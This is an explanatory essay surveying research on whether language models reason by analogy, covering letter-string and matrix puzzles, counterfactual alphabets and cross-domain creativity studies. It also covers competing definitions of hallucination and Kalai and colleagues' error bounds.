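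Bartha's example starts from the fact that, of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. Does the cube have the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area? Bartha's method is to look at the proof for rectangles and ask whether each step has a counterpart for boxes. One proof uses the rule that the average of two positive numbers is never smaller than the square root of their product. For sides $a$ and $b$, this gives

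$$ab \le \left(\frac{a+b}{2}\right)^2$$

with equality only when $a = b$. The perimeter fixes $a + b$, so the square wins. A similar rule holds for three numbers. Applied to the areas of a box's three different faces, it gives

$$(abc)^2 = (ab)(bc)(ca) \le \left(\frac{ab+bc+ca}{3}\right)^3$$

The surface area fixes the right-hand side, and the volume $abc$ is largest when the three faces have equal area, which makes the box a cube. In this case the check produces a proof, but usually it shows only that there is no known obstacle to the transfer.

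That is a weakness, because the less someone knows about the target, the fewer obstacles they will find. A person who had never thought about gaps between cars might see nothing wrong with the prediction drawn from the pipe. According to the encyclopedia, Bartha's conditions may be too vague or too permissive, and nobody has found an acceptable general rule for valid analogical inference. The philosopher John Norton argues that no such rule exists, because each analogy depends on particular facts about its subject. Bartha's conditions are still the most useful for judging a language model's answer, because they point to a step that someone can check.

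### Why an analogy still needs a test

After listing his twelve similarities, Franklin wrote, "Let the experiment be made." Researchers also tested an analogy when they discovered that the drug meperidine relieves pain. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that it made mice curl their tails into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine, and guessed that it might relieve pain too. Tests on animals and then on people confirmed his guess. Nineteenth-century physicists were less successful when they compared atoms to tuning forks and searched the light from atoms for harmonic patterns. Quantum theory later explained that light in an entirely different way.

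Before the tests, both were reasonable ideas to investigate. An analogy can show that a hypothesis deserves attention, but it usually adds no new evidence about the target. The encyclopedia puts the difficulty in terms of probability. Let $H$ be the hypothesis, $K$ what we already know and $E$ the similarities the analogy cites. If $E$ is already part of $K$, then

$$P(H \mid E, K) = P(H \mid K)$$

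so citing the similarities again leaves the probability unchanged. An analogy can still influence how likely a new hypothesis seems at the outset.

There are exceptions. Engineers can predict stresses in a structure by measuring water in a system of pipes, because the same equations govern both within certain limits. The equations and the measurement then give the conclusion real support. Some philosophers go further and argue that laboratory systems obeying the same equations as models of black holes can provide evidence about black holes. Critics reply that nobody knows whether those models describe real black holes.

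An analogy sometimes led Gick and Holyoak's students to a wrong answer. In one version of the story, the general digs a tunnel under the mines. Of the ten students who read it, eight proposed operating on the patient or inserting a tube through the stomach wall, although the problem ruled out surgery. Five of the ten who read no story proposed the same kind of solution, so the tunnel story explains only part of the result. Gentner's 2025 article accordingly treats evaluation as a separate stage after mapping, in which people check an inference against what they know about the target.

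### Analogy as similarity to stored examples

Linguists often use "analogy" in a different sense. If an English speaker invents the verb "spling" and gives it the past tense "splang", they may be following "sing" and "ring". In that case, the past tense is modelled on stored words that sound similar, without a second domain.

Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, tested for this in GPT-J, an open model from 2021 whose training text is public. They generated 200 invented adjectives, such as "friquish" and "cormasive", and checked that neither the adjectives nor the nouns formed from them appeared in that text. They then measured whether GPT-J gave a higher probability to the noun ending in "-ness" or the one ending in "-ity".

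For comparison, they fitted two simpler models to words from the same text, one that applied rules and one that chose the ending used by similar-sounding words. Each model had two versions, one counting every word once and the other counting every occurrence. All four versions predicted "-ity" after "-able" and "-ness" after "-ish", so those regular endings could not distinguish rules from similarity. The less regular endings were more informative. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model agreed with GPT-J.

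| Adjective ending | Rules, each word once | Rules, every occurrence | Similarity, each word once | Similarity, every occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -ive | 65.8 | 66.2 | 62.2 | 68.8 |
| -ous | 65.7 | 61.3 | 61.0 | 70.3 |

The models differed on the invented adjective "pepulative". Most adjectives ending in "-lative" favour "-ity", so the rule model chose "-ity". But "pepulative" sounds particularly similar to "manipulative", and "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the training text against 26 for "manipulativity". GPT-J chose "-ness", as did the similarity model that counted every occurrence.

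That model matched GPT-J best on both endings, but the evidence is fairly modest. Its lead over the better rule model for "-ive" was not statistically significant, and even a coin toss would agree with GPT-J about half the time. Hofmann and colleagues also tested real words. GPT-J more strongly favoured the noun it had seen in training when that noun was common, even for the most regular endings, whereas a pure rule would treat common and rare words alike. This is good evidence that GPT-J stores information about individual words, but weaker evidence about how it handles new ones, since a model could remember familiar nouns and still use a rule for unfamiliar ones.

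The models only partly resemble people, though the University of Oxford's press summary of the study, *Like humans, ChatGPT favours examples and ‘memories’*, stresses the resemblance. When 22 English speakers judged the invented words, GPT-J matched their majority choice on 63 per cent of the "-ive" words and 50 per cent of the "-ous" words. The newer GPT-4 matched it on 44 and 40 per cent. People seem to give each known word equal weight, while both models give common words more weight.

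On the definitions used here, GPT-J's behaviour is pattern recognition, although there is a case for calling it transfer because the relation between "selfish" and "selfishness" carries over to "friquish" and "friquishness". It counts as recognition because the source and target are both English adjectives and the question already specifies the relation. The model only needs to find similar words and form the noun the same way, which is interpolation between neighbouring cases. The invented words rule out verbatim recall, so the study shows that recognition can extend to words a model has never seen. It does not test whether a model can carry a structure from one subject to another.

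## Whether language models transfer by analogy

Much of the debate over whether language models can carry a structure from one setting to another has been about small letter puzzles. If abcd changes to abce, how should ijkl change? Most people answer ijkm. The strings abcd and ijkl share no letters, but both consist of consecutive letters of the alphabet, and the solver carries that relation over, much as structure mapping describes. Someone could also read the change as "replace the last letter with e" and answer ijke. That rule is valid but less abstract, and researchers normally count only the abstract answer as correct.

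### The claim that GPT-3 had learned to reason by analogy

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2023), in *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, gave puzzles like this to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and to 57 students. GPT-3's odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times the students'. It also beat the average of 40 students on "digit matrices", grids of numbers with one cell missing. If the rows are 3 5 7, then 1 3 5, then 5 7 and a blank, the answer is 9. (The best student solved every matrix, which GPT-3 did not.)

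GPT-3 had no special training for these tasks and was given no solved examples beforehand (a *zero-shot* test). It also tended to struggle with the same problems as the students. Webb and colleagues concluded that an ability to solve new problems by analogy had emerged from ordinary training on text.

Some of the problems involved words as well as letters. For example, if abc changes to abd, then "cold cool warm" should change to "cold cool hot". GPT-3 did well on problems of this kind. It surely learned the temperature scale from its training text, but a model that only continued a familiar list would write "hot" after "warm", whereas the puzzle requires replacing "warm" with "hot". So GPT-3 seems to have carried over at least the idea of replacing the last item with the next one.

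### Shuffling the alphabet

Hodel and West (2024) objected in *Response* that GPT-3's training data might have included such problems. Webb and colleagues had acknowledged during peer review that a number of web pages discuss letter-string puzzles. Hodel and West also did not accept the shared pattern of difficulty as a sign of human-like reasoning. People may have posted fewer solutions to the puzzles they find harder, leaving GPT-3 with less to learn from.

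They therefore ran an altered-problem test. They shuffled the alphabet into the order xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse, printed the new order in the prompt and asked for answers that followed it. The table shows one worked problem in each alphabet.

| Step | Ordinary alphabet | Shuffled alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| Read the example | abcd → abce | bfzt → bfzn |
| Find what changed | the last letter, from d to e | the last letter, from t to n |
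| Find the relation | e comes straight after d | n comes straight after t |
| Match the new string to the old one | in ijkl, l is in d's place | in pdic, c is in t's place |
| Apply the relation | m comes straight after l | s comes straight after c |
| Answer | ijkm | pdis |

The steps are the same, and the prompt contains everything the solver needs. A wrong answer can also be informative. For example, a solver who reverted to the ordinary alphabet would probably answer pdid, because d normally follows c.

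Hodel and West's second change made the letters move two places instead of one. In the ordinary alphabet, abcd then becomes abcf, and ijkl becomes ijkn. With both changes together, GPT-3 scored under 10 per cent on four of the six problem types. It held up on the other two, deleting a repeated letter and sorting letters into order, which only require removing or rearranging the given letters. The 121 students tested did about as well on the changed problems as on the originals.

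Hodel and West used the students to check that the new problems were fair. They did not treat the students' success as proof that GPT-3 lacked the ability to reason about new problems. They point out that adults would probably outscore children on these puzzles, and nobody would conclude from this that children lack that ability.

### Did the models understand the new alphabet?

Like Wu and colleagues with base nine, Hodel and West included *comprehension checks*, easier tasks that show whether a model has grasped the changed rule. One check used the shuffled alphabet with steps of one letter. GPT-3 kept at least 30 per cent of its original accuracy on five of the six problem types, which they considered sufficient. That is a low bar, since a model could lose two-thirds of its accuracy and still pass.

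Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, checked more directly whether models could read an altered alphabet. They created 28 alphabets with 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters out of place, and others made of symbols that weren't letters. They then asked the models which letter came just after or just before a given one. GPT-4, at least, could read the new order in the alphabets where letters had moved, since it named the next letter correctly every time and the previous one 97 per cent of the time. GPT-3 was right about the next letter 82 per cent of the time.

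Lewis and Mitchell also tested 263 people. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over all the alphabets. An "extra difference" is a further mismatch between the example and the new string. In one such problem, abcd still changes to abce, but the new string is iijjkkll, so the solver has to treat each pair of letters as a unit and answer iijjkkmm.

| Extra differences | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
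|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4 | 48.8 | 35.0 | 45.2 |
| One | 35.8 | 33.3 | 17.5 | 27.1 |
| Two | 31.7 | 19.4 | 13.1 | 21.9 |
| Three | 26.0 | 16.0 | 7.8 | 19.5 |

The first row is the strongest evidence against the original claim. On those problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did worse as the alphabet became stranger, and worst with symbols. The lower rows show that whatever ability people have to carry a relation across is also fragile. With three extra differences, people got only about a quarter right, and neither they nor the models did much better with the ordinary alphabet.

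### A new task with a familiar layout

Webb, Holyoak and Lu pointed out in a 2024 preprint that they had designed the digit matrices from scratch, so GPT-3 could not have found the answers on the internet. This is a good reply to the worry about training data because it rules out verbatim recall, but GPT-3 could still have used a method that works only when a problem is laid out in a certain way.

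Lewis and Mitchell looked for such a method by letting the blank appear anywhere in the matrix. In the original matrices, it was always in the bottom right-hand corner. In a separate test, they left the blank in that corner but replaced the digits with symbols.

| Version | People (% correct) | GPT-4 (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.5 | 81.0 |
| Symbols instead of digits | 70.4 | 79.2 |
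| Blank moved | 77.1 | 47.7 |

GPT-4 did well on matrices with unfamiliar content but poorly when the blank was in an unfamiliar position. It correctly located the blank in all nine positions of a simple matrix, so failure to locate it can't explain the poor results. A more likely explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to supply the next piece of text, and the answer is the next piece of text only when the blank is in the last cell. A blank in the first cell requires working backwards from the later cells. If this explanation is right, GPT-4 had picked up the rules of the matrices but could apply them reliably in only one direction.

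A test with stories gave a similar result. The solver reads one story and chooses which of two others has the same pattern of cause and effect. GPT-4 was right on all 18 problems when the correct story came first, but on only 13 when it came second. People scored 78 per cent either way. Eighteen problems are not many, but the order of the options shouldn't affect the answer, because it has nothing to do with the analogy.

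### Was it only a problem with counting?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, instead attributed the failures with the shuffled alphabet to difficulty with counting. They argued that a model has to work out each letter's position in a list to solve these problems, and that language models were known to be bad at counting. If so, the failures are weak evidence about whether models can reason by analogy.

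They tested this with a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. GPT-4 solved 21.7 per cent of the problems without code, but did about as well as people with it. The code-running version scored 22.5 per cent when told not to use code, so the code itself made the difference. Letting GPT-4 write out its reasoning first helped a little, but it still did much worse than people.

Without being told to do so, GPT-4 wrote programs that converted letters to their positions in the problem's reordered alphabet. In one problem, bfzt became 6, 7, 8, 9 and bfzn became 6, 7, 8, 10, so the rule is to increase the last number by one. Applying that rule to pdic, which is 21, 22, 23, 24, gives 21, 22, 23, 25, or pdis. GPT-4's errors also resembled people's, in that 38 per cent of them followed a valid but less abstract rule, compared with 39 per cent of the human errors that Lewis and Mitchell had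 recorded.

Lewis and Mitchell replied that people can see that n follows t in a reordered alphabet without knowing that t is the ninth letter. Hofstadter and Mitchell had designed letter-string problems to test general ideas such as "next", and had said explicitly that arithmetic should play no part. Lewis and Mitchell also noted that code helped less with sorting and with repairing a faulty sequence, where converting letters to numbers was not as useful.

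Lewis and Mitchell found that GPT-4 could nearly always name the next letter in a new alphabet. But Webb and colleagues found that when it was given two letters no more than two places apart, it correctly stated the distance between them only 10.8 per cent of the time. So GPT-4 could apply the relation "next", but apparently had trouble recognising it from an example, which is the third step in the worked problem.

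Webb and colleagues treat that step as preparation that the solver must finish before the analogy begins. But working out how two things are related is a large part of what makes an analogy hard, so on this view the code did part of the reasoning. Musker and colleagues similarly criticized structure mapping for starting from relations that someone has already described.

Webb and colleagues accept that the code turned an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one about numbers, but they say people also understand new things by mapping them onto things they know. This is a fair point about GPT-4 and the code as a combined system, which found a useful way to restate the problem without being told to. That makes it hard to argue that GPT-4 could solve only near-copies of its training text, but it does not show that GPT-4 could identify the relation without the code.

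### Analogies that depend on meaning

Most analogies outside the laboratory involve meaning, which letter strings almost entirely lack. Musker and colleagues paired words with symbols and compared several models with 194 university students, most of them undergraduates. In one problem, "square" goes with CCC, "rectangle" with ccc and "circle" with CC. The answer for "oval" is cc, because the stretched version of a shape gets lowercase letters. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama-405B were not significantly worse than people on these basic problems, but smaller models did much worse.

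A solver could get this answer from the symbols alone, since CCC, ccc, CC suggests cc even with the words covered up. Musker and colleagues therefore wrote a harder version in which the symbols are not enough. "Torso" goes with V and "shirt" with V#V, while "foot" goes with Z and "head" with M. The solver must say what goes with "hat". The answer is M#M, because a hat covers a head as a shirt covers a torso. Anyone who ignored the words would be right about a quarter of the time. People and Claude 3 scored about 70 per cent, while GPT-4 and Llama-405B scored about 35 per cent. Claude 3 must have used the meanings of the words here, but the other two models may mostly have been completing patterns of symbols.

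The next changes tested how easily a solver could be thrown off course:

- **An irrelevant row:** a line such as "pillow" with an unrelated string of symbols cost people and all three models about 25 percentage points each.
- **A different order:** listing "rectangle" and "circle" before "square" made no real difference to people but clearly hurt the models.
- **Unrelated words:** with "banana", "fireplace", "bean" and "plug" in place of the shapes, people lost about 15 points, Claude 3 about 50 and GPT-4 about 60.

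The unrelated words separated models from people, but the irrelevant row, which is the most natural kind of distraction, did not. People apparently noticed that the words meant nothing and turned to the symbols. Claude 3 and GPT-4 scored about 80 and 90 per cent when they completed the symbols with no words present, but they did not switch to that method when the words were useless. This failure would be odd for a system that only matches surface patterns, because the surface pattern of the symbols was enough to find the answer. The models may have treated the unrelated words as if they were meaningful.

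People could also be misled. When only the last word was wrong, as in "square", "rectangle", "circle", "lime", they scored about 50 points lower than with the symbols alone.

The study gives some support to both sides of the letter-string dispute. GPT-4 did badly when the number of symbols mattered, as in the puzzle about animals' legs, but matched people when only their type mattered. This fits the idea that counting was the obstacle. But trouble with counting can't explain why the order of the rows affected the results, even for Claude 3, the best of the models.

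### The same problems in 2025 and 2026

All of these models are now old, and researchers can no longer run the GPT-3 version behind the original claim. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, de Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) repeated the experiments with Mixtral-8x7B, which anyone can download. They confirmed the main effects for the digit matrices, so this part of the original result did not depend on a peculiarity of GPT-3.

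In November 2026, Long, Xu and Parhi gave the shuffled-alphabet problems to five recent models (*Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*). Each model answered 600 problems with steps of one letter and 600 with steps of two.

| Model | Steps of one (% correct) | Steps of two (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2 | 97.3 |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5 | 85.3 |
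| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3 | 62.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7 | 29.5 |

The people in Webb and colleagues' 2025 study scored 51.5 per cent with steps of two. Four of the five models scored higher, and GPT-5.4 made almost no mistakes. Long and colleagues describe no use of code, so a model no longer seems to need a separate program to do the counting. GPT-5.4 could reason before answering, whereas Webb and colleagues had told GPT-4, in the version without code, to give only the answer. At its lowest effort setting, GPT-5.4 still scored 89.3 per cent with steps of one.

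The best models have overcome the failure that Hodel and West reported, but it is less clear whether they did so by analogy, because the test was no longer new by 2026. Hodel and West had published the shuffled alphabet and the code for generating the problems, and later models may have trained on both. Publication can't be the whole explanation, since all five developers could have collected the same pages and GLM-5.3 still failed most of the problems with steps of two. But it makes GPT-5.4's score weaker evidence of analogy than the same score would have been in 2023. Long and colleagues used only one of the roughly $4 \times 10^{26}$ possible orderings of 26 letters. Using a newly shuffled alphabet for each problem would largely remove the doubt.

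In one type of problem, the solver has to repair a sequence. For example, xlwrt becomes xlwft, because each letter should be two places after the one before it and r breaks the pattern. With steps of two, Qwen3.8-27B, one of the weaker models, repaired only 3 per cent of these sequences but averaged about 75 per cent on the other five types of problem. A solver with one general grasp of "two places later" should score more evenly across the types. Qwen3.8-27B seems more likely to have several separate methods, some of which work. Long and colleagues are more cautious and say that accuracy alone cannot show the cause.

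### When the relation is itself a learned pattern

Word analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman" show how hard it can be to separate transfer from recognition. A classic theory treats each word as a point in space, so that the relation between two words is the step from one point to the other. To complete "A is to B as C is to D", the solver takes the step from A to B and starts it at C:

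$$D \approx C + (B - A)$$

In the analogy "man is to woman as king is to queen", the four words can be represented as points that form a parallelogram. Software can work out the positions of these points from which words tend to occur near each other in text, so the step from "king" to "queen" is a regularity in how people write. A system that solves the analogy this way carries a relation from one pair of words to another, but the relation is also a pattern it learned from familiar material.

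Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, collected answers to 846 such problems from six models and compared them with people's answers from an earlier study. New participants rated a large sample and preferred the answers of five of the six models to people's, though by no more than 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. The models' advantage disappeared when the comparison covered only the most common answers. People's best answers were as good as the models', but people also gave many poor ones.

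Raters preferred some of the models' answers to the best human answer. For "enigma is to puzzlement as explosion is to", they preferred the models' "shock" to a person's "chaos". Many answers came only from models, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that the models were probably not copying. This is weak evidence, because an answer missing from a few dozen people's replies could still be common in trillions of words of text. The parallelogram also does not show how the models reached their answers, because the positions came from separate software.

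### Borrowing from a distant subject

In every test so far, the prompt supplied the source, so the solver never had to think of a useful comparison unprompted. These puzzles therefore test mapping, not retrieval. This counts against the suggestion in *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, that GPT models failed with new alphabets partly because of a problem with retrieval.

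The subjects are also close together, often two strings of letters. Liu led a second study with much more distant subjects, *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity* (Liu, Dubova and colleagues, 2026). In it, 140 people and seven models were asked to invent features for ten everyday products, such as cars and backpacks. In one condition, the people and models received a random source of inspiration, such as a cactus or a pickle, and had to turn one of its properties into a feature. In the other, they had no source and started from something users needed. Other people then rated the ideas on five-point scales.

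The random source raised people's average originality score from 2.57 to 2.93. The models scored higher than people in both conditions, but overall the source did not make the models' ideas more original. The two best models, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, did improve when the source was far enough from the product, by 0.12 points for the more distant half of the pairs and 0.24 for the most distant tenth. One explanation in the study is that models already reach fairly remote ideas without help, so only a very remote source adds anything.

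People and models also borrowed different things from the source object. Asked for a car inspired by a pickle, many people suggested bumpy green paint, while a model suggested a coating with tiny capsules of brine that would seal scratches. For a backpack inspired by a cactus, people proposed thorns to deter thieves, and a model proposed fine spines that would collect drinking water from the air. On a scale from surface features to underlying structure, most of the models' ideas were near the structural end and most of the people's were near the surface end. Liu did this scoring alone, so having someone else repeat it would be worthwhile.

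In Gentner's terms, the models produced the better analogies, since they carried over how something works instead of how it looks. But they may not have worked out those mechanisms from the pickle or the cactus. Carmakers were selling self-healing paint years before these models existed, and engineers had already copied cactus spines to collect fog. A model could have recalled the paint through pattern recognition and added the analogy to pickles afterwards to justify it.

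Random pairing makes it unlikely that the training text contained many pickle-inspired cars, but it can't rule out this route, because the model only needs to know about pickles and car paint separately. The condition without a source is a partial check, since an idea that appears just as often when the prompt never mentions a pickle probably didn't come from the pickle. For most pairs, the average scores are consistent with the source not having produced the ideas, but the gains from the most distant sources suggest that the comparison sometimes contributed. Averages can't show where any one idea came from. The raters also judged short descriptions, so they could assess whether a brine-filled coating sounded original or useful, but not whether it would seal a scratch.

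## What counts as a hallucination

Researchers disagree about whether to judge a hallucination by comparing the output with a document the user supplied, everything the model had to go on, or the facts. If a model said a brine-filled coating would seal scratches and it turned out not to, some researchers would call that a hallucination and others wouldn't. This disagreement makes studies hard to combine. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review of 21 sources, did not pool its sources' results, partly because those sources defined hallucination differently.

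### Three definitions and five hard cases

Hallucination can be defined in three ways. The narrowest definition is content that contradicts a supplied source. If a report says a company was founded in 1987 and the model's summary says 1978, the summary contains a hallucination, even if 1978 is correct. The second definition covers content that no source supports, such as a founder's name that appears neither in the report nor in anything else the model has processed. The third covers content that is false about the world, whatever the source says.

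Many researchers call a hallucination *intrinsic* when it contradicts material supplied to the model and *extrinsic* otherwise, but they don't all define "extrinsic" the same way. Kalai and colleagues apply it to content that contradicts the training data or external reality. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) report that an earlier survey used it for fabrications that nobody can verify.

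The table applies each definition literally to five cases.

| Case | Contradicts a supplied source? | Lacks any source? | False about the world? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lucky guess:** the model guesses a birthday and is right | No | Yes | No |
| **Outdated fact:** it names a mayor who lost an election after its training data ended | Only if the prompt names the new mayor | No | Yes |
| **Arithmetic slip:** it says that 4,817 − 352 is 4,475 | Yes, if the source includes what follows from it | Yes | Yes |
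| **Fiction on request:** it writes a story about an invented detective | Only if the story breaks the user's instructions | Yes | Yes |
| **Failed analogy:** it says that atoms give off light in harmonics because they vibrate like tuning forks | No | Depends on whether an analogy counts as a source | Yes |

A lucky guess is correct but unsupported. Şenol and colleagues built a test around questions that a model should not be able to answer reliably, such as those about invented people or very recent events. One of their scores gives credit only for abstaining or hedging, while another gives credit for anything except an unqualified false answer. The gap between the two scores is the share of all replies that were unqualified and correct. Some of these will be lucky guesses and others will reflect real knowledge, since a quarter of the questions concern obscure but true facts.

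With the outdated fact, the model had a source for a slightly different claim. An article from 2025 is good evidence that someone was mayor in 2025 and weaker evidence that they still are. If the model gives the date along with the name, its answer is true and supported.

The arithmetic slip shows that "source" is too narrow a word. Perhaps no document states that 4,817 − 352 is 4,465, so a definition that required one would count even the correct answer as a hallucination. A valid calculation must also count as support. Kalai and colleagues class a similar mistake, miscounting the letters in a word, as an intrinsic hallucination because the prompt contains everything needed to count them correctly, though many people would simply call it an error.

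Fiction counts as hallucination under two of the definitions unless they are limited to content stated as fact. With that limit, a fictional detective is not a hallucination, but a note after the story claiming that a real murder inspired it could still be one.

The failed analogy compared atoms to tuning forks, and before 1870 physicists could reasonably expect to find harmonics in the light from atoms. If a model trained only on text from before then suggested looking for harmonics because atoms may behave like tuning forks, the suggestion would be well supported. The model would go beyond the evidence if it stated that atoms give off light in harmonics, because the analogy was only a reason to look for them.

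The working definition, content stated as fact without support, handles these cases better than the literal versions. Under it, the lucky guess and the arithmetic slip are hallucinations, the story is not, and the outdated fact and the analogy may or may not be, depending on how the model words them. But support is harder to check than truth. A researcher can look up a birthday in a minute but may never find out whether the model's training text contained it. This is probably why most measurements count false answers rather than unsupported ones.

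### The dispute over the word

In psychology, a hallucination is a perceptual experience without an outside stimulus, but a model answering a question doesn't perceive anything. Several writers have proposed replacements for the word, but these are analogies too, since each applies ideas about human minds to chatbots.

An early proposal was to call these errors *confabulation*. *LLMs confabulate not hallucinate* (2023) compares models to people with amnesia who invent a plausible story about an event they attended instead of admitting that they can't remember it. *Confabulating instead of hallucinating in ChatGPT and generative AI errors* (2023) points out that people who confabulate neither intend to deceive nor realise that what they say is false. The comparison suits the three wrong birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Tauman Kalai, because the model apparently lacked the date and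 produced plausible ones instead.

Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, object that a person who confabulates in this way seems to remember something from their own past, and a chatbot has no personal past. That rules out a literal reading, but the word's supporters only need the resemblance in how the gap gets filled. A more practical problem is that some researchers now use the word in a narrower sense. In *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, it means a hallucination in which the model lacks the knowledge to answer and gives arbitrary replies that can change from one attempt to the next. The three birthdays fit this sense, but a model that named Sydney as Australia's capital every time would not be confabulating. (The related distinction between associated and unassociated hallucinations depends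 on evidence from inside the model.)

The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in 2024 that ChatGPT produces *bullshit*. They took the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished liars, who know the truth and try to hide it, from bullshitters, who don't care whether what they say is true. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* argues that these programs are bullshit machines because they cannot care about truth. The best argument for the term is that it describes how a model produces an answer, whether or not the answer is true. It therefore applies equally to a birthday the model guesses correctly and one it gets wrong, as does a definition based on support.

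Hicks and colleagues distinguish hard bullshit, which involves an intention to mislead people about the speaker's agenda, from soft bullshit, which doesn't. They are confident only that ChatGPT produces the soft kind. Pantsar and Fabry reply that even this claim wrongly assumes that a chatbot has an agenda. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* also objects that a model's outputs only look like assertions.

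A lack of concern for truth can't be enough to make an output bullshit. A pocket calculator has no such concern, but nobody calls its sums bullshit, because its design makes them reliable. Fisher (2024) takes a more careful position in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*. She argues that a model bullshits if it answers a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true, but that suitable guardrails can prevent this, so on her account the word fits only some systems.

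Pantsar and Fabry reject all three words. They argue that a metaphor fails if the two domains are too different, if there is no workable mapping between them, or if the source domain is itself unclear. "Hallucination" fails in every way, because chatbots have no conscious experience, because producing text is more like an action than a perception, and because experts don't agree on what human hallucinations are. They would prefer plain terms such as "factually incorrect" and "wrong". Their most serious worry is that people will take the metaphors literally and believe that chatbots perceive or intend things. (The abstract of the version that Pantsar and Fabry published in 2026 mentions only "hallucinating" and "bullshitting", so they may regard "confabulating" as less of a rival now.)

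But "wrong" doesn't cover the same cases. The lucky guess isn't wrong, and the outdated fact is wrong even though the model had a source for it. "Unsupported" is just as plain and fits better. Words can also lose their original meaning, as "memory" has for computers. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, argue that a precise metaphor can improve understanding among researchers and the public. Pantsar and Fabry could answer that "memory" is less likely to mislead because computers didn't use to hold conversations. The dispute depends partly on how many users are misled, which neither side has measured.

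A more radical claim is that everything a model writes is hallucination. Glassner, in *Chatbots Hallucinate Everything, Always*, imagines a shop's chatbot that lists an invented variety, "Upright Harold", among its apples. People call such inventions hallucinations, but the chatbot produced "Granny Smith" in the same way, by predicting the next word. KMWorld's *On Chat AI and BS* compares a model to someone in the desert who constantly hallucinates oases, some of which happen to exist. The claim is a useful warning that a model can write something false without malfunctioning.

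As KMWorld's article acknowledges, however, calling every output a hallucination doesn't explain why most of the statements are true. Models can't be naming capitals correctly by luck. The claim is about how answers are produced, and answers produced the same way can still differ in how well they are supported. If "hallucination" covers every output, we need another word for cases like the invented apple.

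### From sorting statements to generating them

Kalai and colleagues avoid the dispute by analysing errors in general. They ask which errors to expect from a model after pretraining, even if every sentence in its training text is true. To answer this, they compare writing statements with the easier task of sorting them into valid and invalid ones.

1. Take all the plausible replies to a question and divide them into valid replies, $V$, and errors, $E$. "I don't know" counts as valid. The model's error rate, $\text{err}$, is the probability that it generates a reply from $E$.
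2. Create a sorting test called Is-It-Valid. Half the items are valid replies, in the proportions found in the kind of text the model learns from, and half are errors picked at random.
3. Use the model as the sorter. It labels a reply valid if it gives that reply a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors, and invalid otherwise. The share of items it labels wrongly is $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$.

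Kalai and colleagues prove that

$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Roughly, the model generates errors at least twice as often as it mislabels replies. The last term, $\delta$, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the replies it labels valid and their total probability in the underlying text. A small $\delta$ is a weak form of *calibration*, the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

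For example, suppose a model is asked for the birthday of a person who is missing from its training set. There are two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates. Suppose also that text of this kind gives the right date 90 per cent of the time and "I don't know" the other 10 per cent. The model can learn to abstain one time in ten. Nothing in its training favours any date for this person, so it spreads the other 90 per cent of the probability evenly over all 365.

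Each date then has a probability of about 0.0025, just below the cut-off of $1/364$, or about 0.0027. The model labels "I don't know" valid and every date invalid, including the right one. The right date makes up 45 per cent of the sorting test, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 0.45. The model abstains exactly as often as the text does, so $\delta$ is zero and

$$\text{err} \ge 2 \times 0.45 - \frac{2}{364} \approx 0.895$$

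The model's actual error rate is $0.9 \times 364/365$, or about 0.898, so in this case the bound is very close.

A model that always said "I don't know" would make no errors. It would give that reply a probability of 1, compared with 0.1 in the text, so $\delta$ would be 0.9 and the formula would no longer imply any errors. But pretraining pushes the probabilities back towards the proportions in the text, because this makes the model better at predicting the text. Kalai and colleagues therefore conclude that cleaning up the training text and adding examples of abstention would not be enough.

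Under the theory, a lucky guess is valid. This hardly matters for birthdays, since a blind guess is right only one time in 365. But half of all blind guesses on true-or-false questions are right, so about twice as many of them would be hallucinations if the term meant unsupported answers rather than false ones.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues estimate how often a model will encounter a fact that was not in its training data, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. A collection in which many facts appear only once is likely to be missing many others. If 200 of 1,000 mentions of birthdays are of people who appear only once, about 20 per cent of future mentions will probably be of someone new.

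The share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once is the *singleton rate*, $\text{sr}$. For facts with no pattern connecting them, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99 per cent,

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples and $|E|$ is the smallest number of wrong answers to any of the questions. They summarise this by saying that if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20 per cent of them. The corrections can be large, though. With a million examples, the term containing $N$ takes off about 12 percentage points, and with a hundred million it takes off about 1.5.

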